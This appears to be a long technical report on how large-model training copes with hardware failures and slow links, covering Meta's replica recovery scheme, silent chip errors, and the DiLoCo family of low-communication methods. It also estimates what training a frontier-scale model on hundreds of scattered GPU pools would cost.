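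Spare servers remove most of the search time. ByteDance keeps enough spares to cover 99% of days, all of them already checked and loaded with the software. For a job on 1,024 servers, that means four spares, or 0.4%. The K2 team kept four spares for 60 servers (7%), and the B200 cluster had three for 60 (5%).

Restarting a job achieves little if the faulty server is still in it. Kokolis and colleagues used 28 days of records to set criteria for identifying servers that repeatedly caused jobs to fail but passed routine checks. They found 40 such servers, and removing them cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. When ByteDance's engineers can't quickly identify the faulty server, they remove the whole suspect group. In a 9,600-GPU job, that typically means eight servers, of which six or seven are healthy. This is worthwhile when 1,200 servers are waiting, but a pool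 of 64 servers would lose an eighth of its capacity.

Many faults leave the hardware usable. In 19 large ByteDance jobs, restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) made these restarts faster by keeping the model's state in memory that survives a crash of the training program, with a second copy of the program ready to take over. On clusters of up to 72 GPUs, recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than with the best checkpoint methods. The paper also reports over 95% goodput on 131,072 GPUs, but this result is from a simulation that counts only faults that leave the hardware usable.

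### Meta's scheme for 100,000 GPUs

If a job on 100,000 GPUs failed every 18 minutes and took ten minutes to restart, it would do useful work for eight minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues used this estimate to justify a design in which a fault stops one replica while the others continue.

They divided 98,000 H100s into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs across four buildings. The replicas exchange gradients after every step, as in ordinary data parallelism. When a GPU fails:

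1. The other replicas notice after a 60-second time limit.
2. Each surviving replica checks whether all its own GPUs had finished the exchange. If so, it updates its parameters and moves on. If not, it throws the gradients away and repeats the step.
3. The survivors continue with 11 replicas while the broken one gets a new server and restarts, which takes about ten minutes.
4. The repaired replica copies the latest training state from a healthy one while the others compute the next step.
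5. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zero. It receives the same sum as everyone else, applies the same update, and so ends up with identical parameters.

The last step lets a replica catch up without making the others wait, as long as copying takes less time than a training step.

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that goodput rises from 44% to 80% with a total stall of three minutes per failure. The estimate rests on one short test in which they killed a single replica. The measured stalls were about three minutes when the replica failed and 100 seconds when it rejoined, so the three-minute total seems to depend on two software fixes that they had not yet tried at full scale. With the measured stalls, the same calculation gives a goodput of about 72%.

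However, the estimate of one failure every 18 minutes may be too pessimistic. Scaling up from Meta's own 32,000-GPU job gives one every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. The 18-minute figure matches the older research clusters and may come from them. With a failure every 50 minutes, ordinary restarts would give 80% goodput and the new scheme about 93%.

Dropping replicas also changes how much data each step uses. To test the effect, the team trained small mixture-of-experts models on 500 billion tokens using 256 GPUs and removed up to three replicas at a time. The loss fluctuated more for a while but ended up where it would have been without the removals.

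### Why Epoch AI thinks failures will not limit scaling

Epoch AI calculated the size at which a cluster would fail as fast as it could save a checkpoint. If each GPU runs for an average of 50,000 hours between failures and a save takes 2.5 seconds, as with Llama 3, the limit is about 70 million GPUs. If each GPU instead copies its state to four others over a 400 Gbps network, a save takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to 560 million. Both figures assume a model the size of Llama 3's largest. Letting the model grow with the cluster raises the limit to at least 94 billion GPUs, because the network's total capacity also grows. A million-GPU cluster would lose about 20 servers an hour, so even if each took a full day to replace, it would need only 480 spare servers, or under 0.4% of the cluster.

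The argument is right about checkpoints, but its formula leaves out r, the restart time. Suppose each GPU fails once every 50,000 hours on average, and every failure stops the whole job for ten minutes, as in Meta's measurements. With 300,000 GPUs, a failure would then occur about every ten minutes, which is as long as a restart takes. The largest sites today have more equipment than that, so the conclusion holds only if owners shorten restarts or confine them to part of the job, as Meta did. Epoch AI acknowledges that much engineering remains. OpenAI's run on more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra suggests that large developers are managing it.

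### Slow machines and silent errors

A server that slows down can delay a job more than one that fails, because the job keeps running at the slow server's pace. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a study of clusters with over 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had such slowdowns and finished 35% later on average. Another study it cites found that slow participants wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours, though mostly because the work was unevenly divided. Network links can also slow down without failing. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that slowdowns due to congestion last 72 minutes on average. In its simulation of 16 GPUs, one weakened link slowed the whole exchange to that link's speed.

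Meta finds a slow GPU by looking for the one that spends the least time in each exchange, because it arrives last and never has to wait. The same tool diagnoses hangs by a related method, and in a test of about 1,500 deliberately caused hangs it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. The B200 cluster's operators had no measurements of speed at each step and noticed slow servers only when one session ran slower than another.

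The worst failures come from chips that give wrong answers without any error message. Meta reported in a 2025 engineering post that about one device in a thousand has such a fault. The fault can produce an invalid number, which spreads through the job and halts it, or a plausible but wrong gradient, which synchronisation averages into every replica. In the second case, training can go wrong for weeks before anyone notices. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent errors, and Google estimated one every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

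These faults are hard to trace. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, seven servers caused 37 interruptions, and tracing them took from several hours to several days. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such faults. As a last resort, they arrange the servers in a grid and rerun a shortened version of the job, once on each row and once on each column. The bad server is the one in both the faulty row and the faulty column.

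### What this means for small pools

A run of Grok 4's size could be done in 100 days by 283 pools of 512 H100s. If each GPU averages 50,000 hours between failures, a single pool fails about once every four days, which is manageable, but a failure occurs somewhere among the 283 pools every 21 minutes. On the B200 cluster, loading the checkpoint and data after a restart took 33 minutes on average. If each failure stopped all 283 pools for that long, only about one restart in five would finish before the next failure, and goodput would be around 20% at best.

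If the other pools can keep training when one stops, far less time is lost. Each abnormal stop on the B200 cluster lost about an hour of work plus the 33 minutes of loading, which together made up under 3% of the time between stops. Scattered pools therefore need a training method that can continue when some pools are missing. Researchers have tested one such method, Decoupled DiLoCo, with simulated failures.

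Meta's scheme shows that the idea works, but its replicas are connected by a fast network, so a repaired replica can copy the training state in tens of seconds. Over a 25 Gbps line, a pool would need 80 minutes to copy the state of a 2.5-trillion-parameter model at 6 bytes per parameter, or 3.6 hours at 16 bytes. The pool can avoid most of this transfer by keeping its own checkpoints, but it still has to fetch the updates the other pools have made in the meantime.

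Rented machines can also disappear while working perfectly. The failure-rate rule doesn't cover this because it assumes independent faults, whereas an owner may take back many machines at once. Kokolis and colleagues saw this inside Meta, where important jobs can displace less important ones after two hours. One 1,024-GPU job crashed and restarted 35 times, displacing 548 other jobs. Outsiders renting a large owner's spare hours would face the same risk. Wan and colleagues mention two systems for such conditions. Bamboo has machines duplicate some of each other's work so that training survives a withdrawal, and Parcae rearranges the job before the machines go. According to Wan and colleagues, both work only with certain ways of dividing the model.

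Failure rates also depend on the operators' skill. Meta went from one interruption per 8,000 GPU-hours with OPT to one per 83,000 in its 32,000-GPU job. Better chips and different counting explain some of this change, but so do years of work on checks and repairs. By the time of Llama 3, staff had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of open models on a new shared cluster, where someone had to resubmit the job by hand after every error. Once other users arrived, the job also had to wait for free servers. On the B200 cluster, automatic retries restarted training in 4 of 12 cases, against 12.5% for manual attempts, and typical downtime fell from 3.3 hours to 1.9. Those samples are small, but the improvement is plausible.

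Large owners have published many of their methods, but a newcomer would need access to the hardware to use them. On the B200 cluster, five organisations had to pool their monitoring data to explain a storage slowdown that had not shown up in tests on two to four servers. At Meta's rate of one silently faulty device in a thousand, the 283 pools would contain about 145 bad GPUs, spread over about 110 pools. Whoever ran the job would have to find these GPUs on other people's machines and persuade each owner to remove them.

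## Experiments on training with rare synchronisation

A run of Grok 4's size on 283 pools could use 25 Gbps lines if the pools exchanged results at most once every 34 steps. Between exchanges, the replicas learn from different data and diverge, so the merged model may be worse than one trained on a single cluster. To measure the difference, researchers have trained the same models both ways, but all were far smaller than Grok 4.

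### The DiLoCo algorithm

Most of these experiments use DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues of Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). It adapts federated averaging, a method for training one model on many phones while each phone keeps its own data. One round has five steps:

1. Every replica copies the shared parameters, θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, the standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) for language models. AdamW scales each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are.
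3. Replica i, now at θᵢ, works out how far it has moved: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The k replicas average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. The outer step treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies Nesterov momentum:

m ← μm + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μm)

The momentum m carries over from earlier rounds, so the outer steps get longer in any direction the replicas keep moving. The 2023 experiments used η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the outer step would average the replicas.

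Only step 4 needs the slow links. It moves as much data as one ordinary gradient exchange, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Replicas do not exchange AdamW's running estimates.

In a toy example, a model has a single parameter, which starts at 10. A value of 4 best fits replica A's data and 6 best fits replica B's, so the best compromise is 5. H is 2, and each inner step uses plain gradient descent to move a replica's parameter a fifth of the way to that replica's best value.

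| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value at the start | 10 | 7.61 |
| Replica A after two inner steps | 7.84 | 6.31 |
| Replica B after two inner steps | 8.56 | 7.03 |
| Average difference, Δ | 1.80 | 0.94 |
| Momentum, m | 1.80 | 2.56 |
| New shared value | 7.61 | 5.34 |

Simple averaging would have given 8.20 after the first round. In the second round, momentum carries the shared value well past the replicas' average of 6.67. The value overshoots to 3.73 in the third round, then moves back towards 5 in later rounds. In real runs the inner learning rate falls during training, so the outer steps shrink too.

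### The first tests

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60 to 400 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. Their main test started with a 150-million-parameter model that had already completed 24,000 ordinary training steps. Eight replicas of it then trained for another 64,000 steps, synchronising every 500. They measured the results by perplexity. If a model has a perplexity of 15, its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

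| Method | Computation | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary data parallelism, batch eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo produced a better model than ordinary data parallelism with the same computation and one five-hundredth of the traffic. However, as the last row shows, the same computation gave a better model still when one replica did it all in sequence. The team acknowledged that DiLoCo gives up some efficiency to save time.

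Adding replicas helped very little. On randomly divided data, going from 8 to 64 replicas lowered perplexity from 15.08 to 14.95. Every replica took the same number of steps, so that improvement of under 1% required eight times the computation. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but every synchronisation still sends the whole model at once while the GPUs wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to DiLoCo.

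Streaming DiLoCo divided the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronised them in turn. With two fragments that each synchronise every 100 steps, the first would do so at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. The total amount of data sent stays the same, but the peak amount sent at once is divided by the number of fragments, which is 8 for a model with 24 layers and 36 for one with 108.

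They also let the replicas go on training while a fragment was in transit. When the result arrives some steps later, each replica applies the outer step and blends the outcome with its own newer version of the fragment:

new fragment = α × local version + (1 − α) × shared version

Overlapping communication with computation reduces waiting time but not the amount of data sent. In tests with a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Delays longer than five steps made training little faster, so the team recommended going no higher than five.

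The third change was to send each value in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, which gives little more than the nearest power of two. The replicas still add the values in 32-bit arithmetic. The team found no loss of quality from the 4-bit format, even at a billion parameters.

The next table combines these savings with the team's simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model that synchronises every 100 steps. The last column gives the link speed at which the GPUs would spend 95% of their time computing. The data columns assume that ordinary training sends 16-bit gradients.

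| Method | Total data | Data per synchronisation | Gbps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1 | 1 | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 1/100 | 1 | 49 |
| With fragments | 1/100 | 1/36 | 11 |
| With fragments and overlap | 1/100 | 1/36 | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit values | 1/400 | 1/144 | 1.1 |

The simulation ignores delays inside each site, but the team measured the effect of rare synchronisation on learning in real training. Two replicas of a billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens and exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 terabytes for ordinary data parallelism. Both methods ended with a loss of 2.45. Four replicas reached 2.47, but they also used batches twice as large and half as many steps.

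Splitting the model into fragments matters more for the 283 pools than the table suggests. Even at 4 bits, exchanging the whole model over their 25 Gbps lines would take as long as 34 training steps, far beyond the recommended delay of five steps. If the model had 108 layers, each of its 36 fragments would take 22 seconds to exchange, or about one step. With each fragment synchronising every 100 steps, the line would be busy only about a third of the time.

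Fragments may also be necessary for stability. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a five-step overlap without fragments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training broke down after about 900 steps with DiLoCo's usual settings and after about 500 with Streaming DiLoCo's.

Training this way takes more memory. Besides the parameters and AdamW's running estimates, each replica has to store the last shared parameters and the outer momentum, which adds two-thirds to the total. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of the additional data in a server's ordinary memory and fetch one fragment at a time, so GPU memory use rises by about 2% for the 100-billion-parameter model.

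### Sending only the largest changes

A replica can send even less data by sending only the largest entries of its parameter difference, but this works badly on its own. Douillard and colleagues found that dropping entries hurt the model significantly more than rounding them to 4 bits. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods, and results got steadily worse as the methods dropped more entries.

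The usual remedy is error feedback, in which the replica keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to the next round's difference. SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), combines it with DiLoCo's rare synchronisation:

e ← βe + Δ

sent = Q(top-k(e))

e ← e − sent

Here e is the stored error, top-k keeps the k largest entries, Q rounds them to a few bits, and β controls how quickly old errors fade. Suppose a model has two parameters that change by 3 and 2 in every round, each replica can send only one entry, and β is 1. Without error feedback, the second parameter would never get an update. With error feedback, the replica sends the 3 in the first round and stores the 2. In the second round, adding the stored 2 to the new changes gives 3 and 4, so the replica sends the 4.

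SparseLoCo divides each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 and picks the largest entries in each block to send. A block has 4,096 entries, so each position takes only 12 bits. If a replica sent one entry in 64, with 4 bits for the value and 12 for the position, it would send 0.25 bits per parameter, a sixteenth of what it would send if it sent every entry at 4 bits. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run that used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters.

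*DeMo* (2024) describes a related method for training that synchronises after every step. Each GPU keeps its own momentum, sends a compressed version of the momentum's strongest components, and subtracts what it has sent. The remainder stays in the momentum and builds up until it is large enough to send, so the momentum also provides error feedback. MuLoCo combines compression with DiLoCo and replaces AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of different directions in each update. According to Horoi and colleagues, MuLoCo tolerates tighter limits on communication and more replicas than DiLoCo.

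Methods that send only the largest entries, such as DeMo, scale poorly to hundreds of pools. Ordinary gradients can be summed on the way, so the amount of data each pool receives doesn't grow with the number of pools. Short lists of large entries don't add up to another short list, because each replica picks different entries, so with DeMo every replica collects every other replica's message. At 0.25 bits per parameter, each of 283 pools would have to download about 70 bits per parameter, compared with about 8 for an exchange of 4-bit values. The saving disappears at around 32 pools unless intermediate nodes add up the lists and compress the sum again.

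### What eight replicas cost

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how DiLoCo's results change with model size and the number of replicas. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter, synchronising every 30 steps. For each size and number of replicas, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with settings predicted from the smaller models, but with no more than four replicas.

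| Parameters | Ordinary data parallelism | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Computation cost of 8 replicas over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 | 2.3× |
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 | 2.0× |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 | 1.7× |
| 335 million | 2.784 | 2.777 | 2.788 | 2.808 | 2.841 | 1.6× |
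| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 | 1.5× |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 | 1.4× |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 1.35× |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – | – |

The middle columns are losses. DiLoCo with one replica saves no traffic, but it reached a lower loss than ordinary training at every size because the outer step itself improves training. The owner of a large cluster can also use one-replica DiLoCo, so it is a fairer baseline than ordinary training.

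The last column turns the gap in loss into computation. The study's curve for one replica has loss falling as N^(−0.096), where N is the number of parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, computation C grows as N², so loss falls as C^(−0.048). A loss that is r times as high therefore costs

r^(1/0.048)

times the computation. A 1% higher loss costs 23% more.

Epoch AI concluded from the same study that going from one replica to eight is like dividing the computation by 1.5. That is a fair middle value, since it matches the 550-million-parameter model exactly but is too low for the smallest models and too high for the largest.

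Epoch AI's second figure, that 10,000 replicas would naively cost a factor of 6, assumes another factor of 1.5 for every further eightfold increase. Ten thousand is 8 to the power 4.43, and 1.5 to that power is 6.0. The study's own combined formula is harsher:

L = 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Under the combined formula, training with M replicas takes M^0.235 times as much compute as training with one, which is 1.6 times for 8 replicas and 8.8 times for 10,000. For 283 pools, the formula gives 3.8 times, compared with 3.0 under Epoch AI's rule.

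### Why the extrapolation is uncertain

Neither rule includes model size, although the table shows the penalty shrinking as models grow. In the simulator from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the penalty is inversely related to model size. The decline in the table is much slower than inverse proportion, since making the model 69 times as large cut the extra computation only from 126% to 35%. If even that slow decline continued up to 2.5 trillion parameters, eight replicas would need about 4% extra computation and 283 would need about 12%.

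So the same losses are consistent with a penalty, with 283 pools, of anywhere from 1.1 to 3.8 times the computation. The two largest models don't settle how large the penalty is. Compared with one replica, four replicas had a loss 0.65% higher at 2.4 billion parameters and 0.48% higher at 10 billion, so the gap was still closing. But the separate curves that Charles and colleagues fitted for each number of replicas implied that four replicas would overtake ordinary data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters. Four replicas still had a loss about 0.3% higher than data parallelism at both 4 and 10 billion.

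Rare synchronisation itself seems to be a smaller problem. In the same study, longer intervals between synchronisations, up to 300 steps, hurt larger models less than smaller ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that the interval wastes 2–10% of the computation in the runs it models.

### Tests with up to 128 replicas

In 2026 two studies, with some of the same researchers, used far more than eight replicas. Both synchronised every 30 steps and kept the total computation fixed. Horoi and colleagues found that standard DiLoCo does badly with small models. With 178 million parameters and 128 replicas, its loss was 16.5% higher than with ordinary data parallelism, whereas the combined formula from Charles and colleagues would have predicted about 6%.

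Batch size probably explains much of the difference. Charles and colleagues searched for the best total batch size for each number of replicas. Horoi and colleagues fixed it at 524,000 tokens, so each of their 128 replicas learned from only about 4,100 tokens per step, or two passages of text.

A larger model did better, but the penalty was still severe. With 512 million parameters and 64 replicas, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.863. Ordinary training of the 178-million-parameter model reached almost the same loss, 2.881, with an eighth of the computation. This implies a penalty of about 8, whereas Epoch AI's rule would give 2.25 for 64 replicas.

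The team's own method, IsoLoCo, changes the outer step. The averaged difference for each weight matrix usually has a few very strong directions, and IsoLoCo gives all directions the same strength before applying momentum. With 64 replicas, this lowered the loss from 2.863 to 2.716. The advantage over DiLoCo shrank when the replicas synchronised less often. With eight replicas of the smaller model, it fell from 2.1% when they synchronised every 30 steps to 0.6% when they synchronised every 240.

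Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* that drift between synchronisations causes only a small part of the penalty. They trained the 178-million-parameter model on 64 replicas that averaged their parameters after every step, so the replicas had no time to drift. With AdamW, the loss still rose from 2.880 to 3.157. Synchronising every 30 steps, with momentum in the outer step, gave a loss of 3.208.

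The main problem is that AdamW rescales each gradient before the replicas average anything. In ordinary data parallelism, the GPUs average their gradients first, which removes much of the noise, and then rescale the result. A replica with a small share of the batch rescales a noisy gradient by a noisy estimate of its usual size, and averaging later can't undo the effect of this. Even without rescaling, splitting a fixed batch among more replicas adds noise, according to a mathematical analysis in *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026).

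Belilovsky and colleagues reduced the problem in two ways. They gave the running estimates a longer memory as the number of replicas rose, and they tried optimisers that spread the noise more evenly. SOAP rotates each update into directions in which the noise is roughly uncorrelated, then rescales it there much as AdamW would. SPlus makes the same rotation but keeps only the sign of each entry, so it doesn't need to estimate sizes at all. These are the losses for the model with 512 million parameters:

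| Inner optimiser | Ordinary data parallelism | 8 replicas | 64 replicas | 96 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.649 | 2.676 |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.646 | 2.663 |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.738 | 2.787 |
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.881 | 2.958 |

With SPlus, 8 replicas matched ordinary data parallelism, and 96 were 2.1% worse. But a cluster owner would choose SOAP, which is better than SPlus when all the GPUs can synchronise at every step. Compared with SOAP in one cluster, the best result was 0.6% worse with 8 replicas, 3.2% worse with 64 and 3.9% worse with 96.

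The study's two model sizes give a rough exchange rate between loss and computation, since about eight times the computation lowered SOAP's loss from 2.816 to 2.563. At that rate, the best results required 1.15 times the computation with 8 replicas, 2.0 times with 64 and 2.4 times with 96. Epoch AI's rule gives 1.5, 2.25 and 2.4. The rule greatly underestimated the penalty for the 2023 version of DiLoCo on small models, but it fits the best methods of 2026 fairly well. For the 178-million-parameter model, the best result with 64 replicas required 2.7 times the computation, so here too the penalty fell as the model grew.

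Replicas can share AdamW's running estimates as well as their parameters. *FoMoE* (2026) reports that this kept training across two to eight sites closer in quality to single-site training than DiLoCo did, with similar traffic.

### Results without a penalty, and the distance to the frontier

Several studies have found no penalty for using a few replicas. Two replicas slightly outperformed ordinary data parallelism in Charles and colleagues' runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that eight replicas matched ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and did comparably well in mixture-of-experts models. That comparison used scores on standard tests, which are less sensitive than loss and could easily miss a gap of 1%.

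All of these models are tiny by current standards. The 10-billion-parameter runs each took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/40,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The runs with 96 replicas took about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/16,000,000 of Grok 4's total. Training a frontier model on scattered GPUs would require both a large model and many replicas, and no study here combines the two.

Each of the 283 pools would also process about 780,000 tokens per step, compared with about 21,000 for each of the 96 replicas, which should make each pool's gradient much less noisy. But large models need large batches because their gradients are noisier relative to what is left to learn, and each pool would still have only 1/283 of the batch the whole run needs. Small experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

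A developer would need about 320 pools to match 283 penalty-free pools in the same 100 days if the penalty keeps shrinking with model size as it did up to 2.4 billion parameters. Under Epoch AI's rule, the developer would need about 1,100 pools, or 570,000 H100s, because each added pool increases the penalty. Under the combined formula, the number is about 1,600.

Larger pools would reduce the penalty, because it depends on the number of replicas, not the number of GPUs. With 35 pools of about 4,100 H100s each, Epoch AI's rule gives a penalty of 2.0 instead of 3.0. But pools of that size are much larger than the underused clusters Cheah described as typical, which have 64 to 512 GPUs.

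## Experiments with unreliable, mixed and small machines

The experiments on rare synchronisation used replicas that stayed available throughout, ran at about the same speed and could each hold the whole model. Surplus machines often meet none of these conditions. They break down or their owners take them back, slow ones can hold up fast ones, and many have too little memory for a large model. Researchers have mostly tested remedies for one of these problems at a time.

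### How Decoupled DiLoCo copes with missing machines

In ordinary DiLoCo, the outer step needs a result from every replica, so a single crashed machine stops the whole run. Google removed that requirement in April 2026 with Decoupled DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* divides the chips into independent groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. A central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared parameters and the outer momentum. The model is in 24 fragments, and one fragment comes due at every step:

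1. Each learner takes inner steps without waiting for anyone. After each step, it reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. The synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. Google usually set the quorum to one.
3. It then waits a little longer, for a grace window, so that more learners can take part.
4. It collects the fragment from every learner that reported in time, and merges these versions with weights that depend on the tokens processed.
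5. It takes the outer step and sends the result to all learners, which overwrite their own version of the fragment and carry on.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise go to waste. An exchange has two training steps in which to finish, so the spare time is

2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + transfer time)

If a step takes 10 seconds, the quorum takes 3 and the transfer takes 9, there are 8 spare seconds. The synchroniser can wait for most of that time without delaying any learner.

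Each learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that takes half as many steps as the others, with batches of the same size, gets half the weight. A learner that takes the same number of steps with half-size batches, perhaps because some of its chips have failed, gets a quarter of the weight. Its weight falls further because smaller batches give noisier updates.

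The merging rule also has to work when the number of learners changes. Google found that the learners' parameter changes are almost perpendicular to one another, so the plain average of M changes is shorter than a typical change by a factor of about √M. With plain averaging, the outer step would therefore shrink whenever more learners joined. Google instead averaged the lengths and directions separately. In a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

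A learner that stalls briefly continues from its old parameters and picks up new fragments as they arrive. After a long absence, it copies the parameters and optimiser state from a healthy learner, which keeps training during the copy. Google requires the copy to finish within one synchronisation cycle (24 steps) so that the returning learner isn't too far out of date.

That limit would be a problem for the 283 pools in the worked example. Copying the model over their 25 Gbps lines would take at least 80 minutes, or about 210 training steps, so the pools would need a much longer cycle or would have to accept staler learners. Even without failures, a 24-step cycle is too short for them because each exchange over their lines takes at least 34 steps.

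### Simulated failures and real models

Google tested the system against failure rates far higher than its own experiments could produce. It assumed that each chip is interrupted once a year on average and used a simulator to generate random failures for up to 2.4 million chips. Each failure removed a block of chips for a random length of time. Google then trained real models on thousands of chips at most, and shrank the batches whenever chips were missing in the simulation.

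The baseline, elastic data-parallel training, also continues without the broken chips, but every chip has to pause for tens of seconds while the job rearranges itself. The table shows goodput under each method:

| Simulated chips | Time between failures | Data-parallel, not elastic | Elastic data-parallel | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
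| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for a job that must stop when chips break. The elastic system's 58% is a fairer baseline.

Assuming one interruption per chip per year is also pessimistic. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 hours between failures is almost six times as long. At that rate, about 860,000 GPUs would fail as often as the 150,000 chips in the first row, where elastic training already reaches 88%. The gain from eight learners is therefore at most about ten percentage points for a well-run cluster of today's size. Surplus machines could easily be interrupted more than once a year, so the gain for them could be larger.

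The largest models in the quality comparison had 9 billion parameters. These are average scores on seven text tests and seven image tests, with eight learners in each Decoupled DiLoCo run:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, data-parallel | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, data-parallel | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
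| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 5 billion, failures of 1.2 million chips | 1 trillion | 69.7 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 58.6 |

Decoupled DiLoCo and data-parallel training scored about the same on text. On images, Decoupled DiLoCo did slightly worse in all three of the shorter runs, but the gap disappeared in the trillion-token run without failures. Differences of a point mean little here, because data-parallel training's image score was higher with simulated failures than without them. The trillion-token runs took about 3 × 10²² FLOP each, roughly 1/17,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

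Using more learners improves goodput but probably lowers quality somewhat. With 16 learners instead of eight, the 2-billion-parameter model's average on image tests fell from 37.6 to 33.6, while its text average hardly changed. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce this drop. It did not test more than 16 learners.

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, connected at 2–5 Gbps. Training was about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre, whereas ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. Google called this comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large run with ordinary data parallelism would reserve more bandwidth. The experiment compared training speed but not the quality of the resulting models.

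### Capacity that comes and goes

The Google experiment most similar to using surplus machines had four permanent learners and one to twelve temporary ones. The temporary learners joined and left in a pattern meant to imitate day and night, and were present for half of the run's total computation. Each run trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the same 128 billion tokens, so extra learners could only shorten the training.

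| Temporary learners | Extra capacity | Shortest possible time | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data-parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 300% | 0.625 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Times are relative to a run with only the four permanent learners. With 300% extra capacity, half of the computation runs at normal speed and the other half at four times that speed, so the shortest possible time is 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the original. Decoupled DiLoCo matched the shortest possible time in every case, so machines joining and leaving caused almost no delay. Data-parallel training lost time whenever new machines had to copy the model, and small amounts of extra capacity made it slower.

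With twelve temporary learners, test scores stayed level and the loss rose by 0.23%. Charles and colleagues' results imply that this rise in loss is like wasting about 5% of the run.

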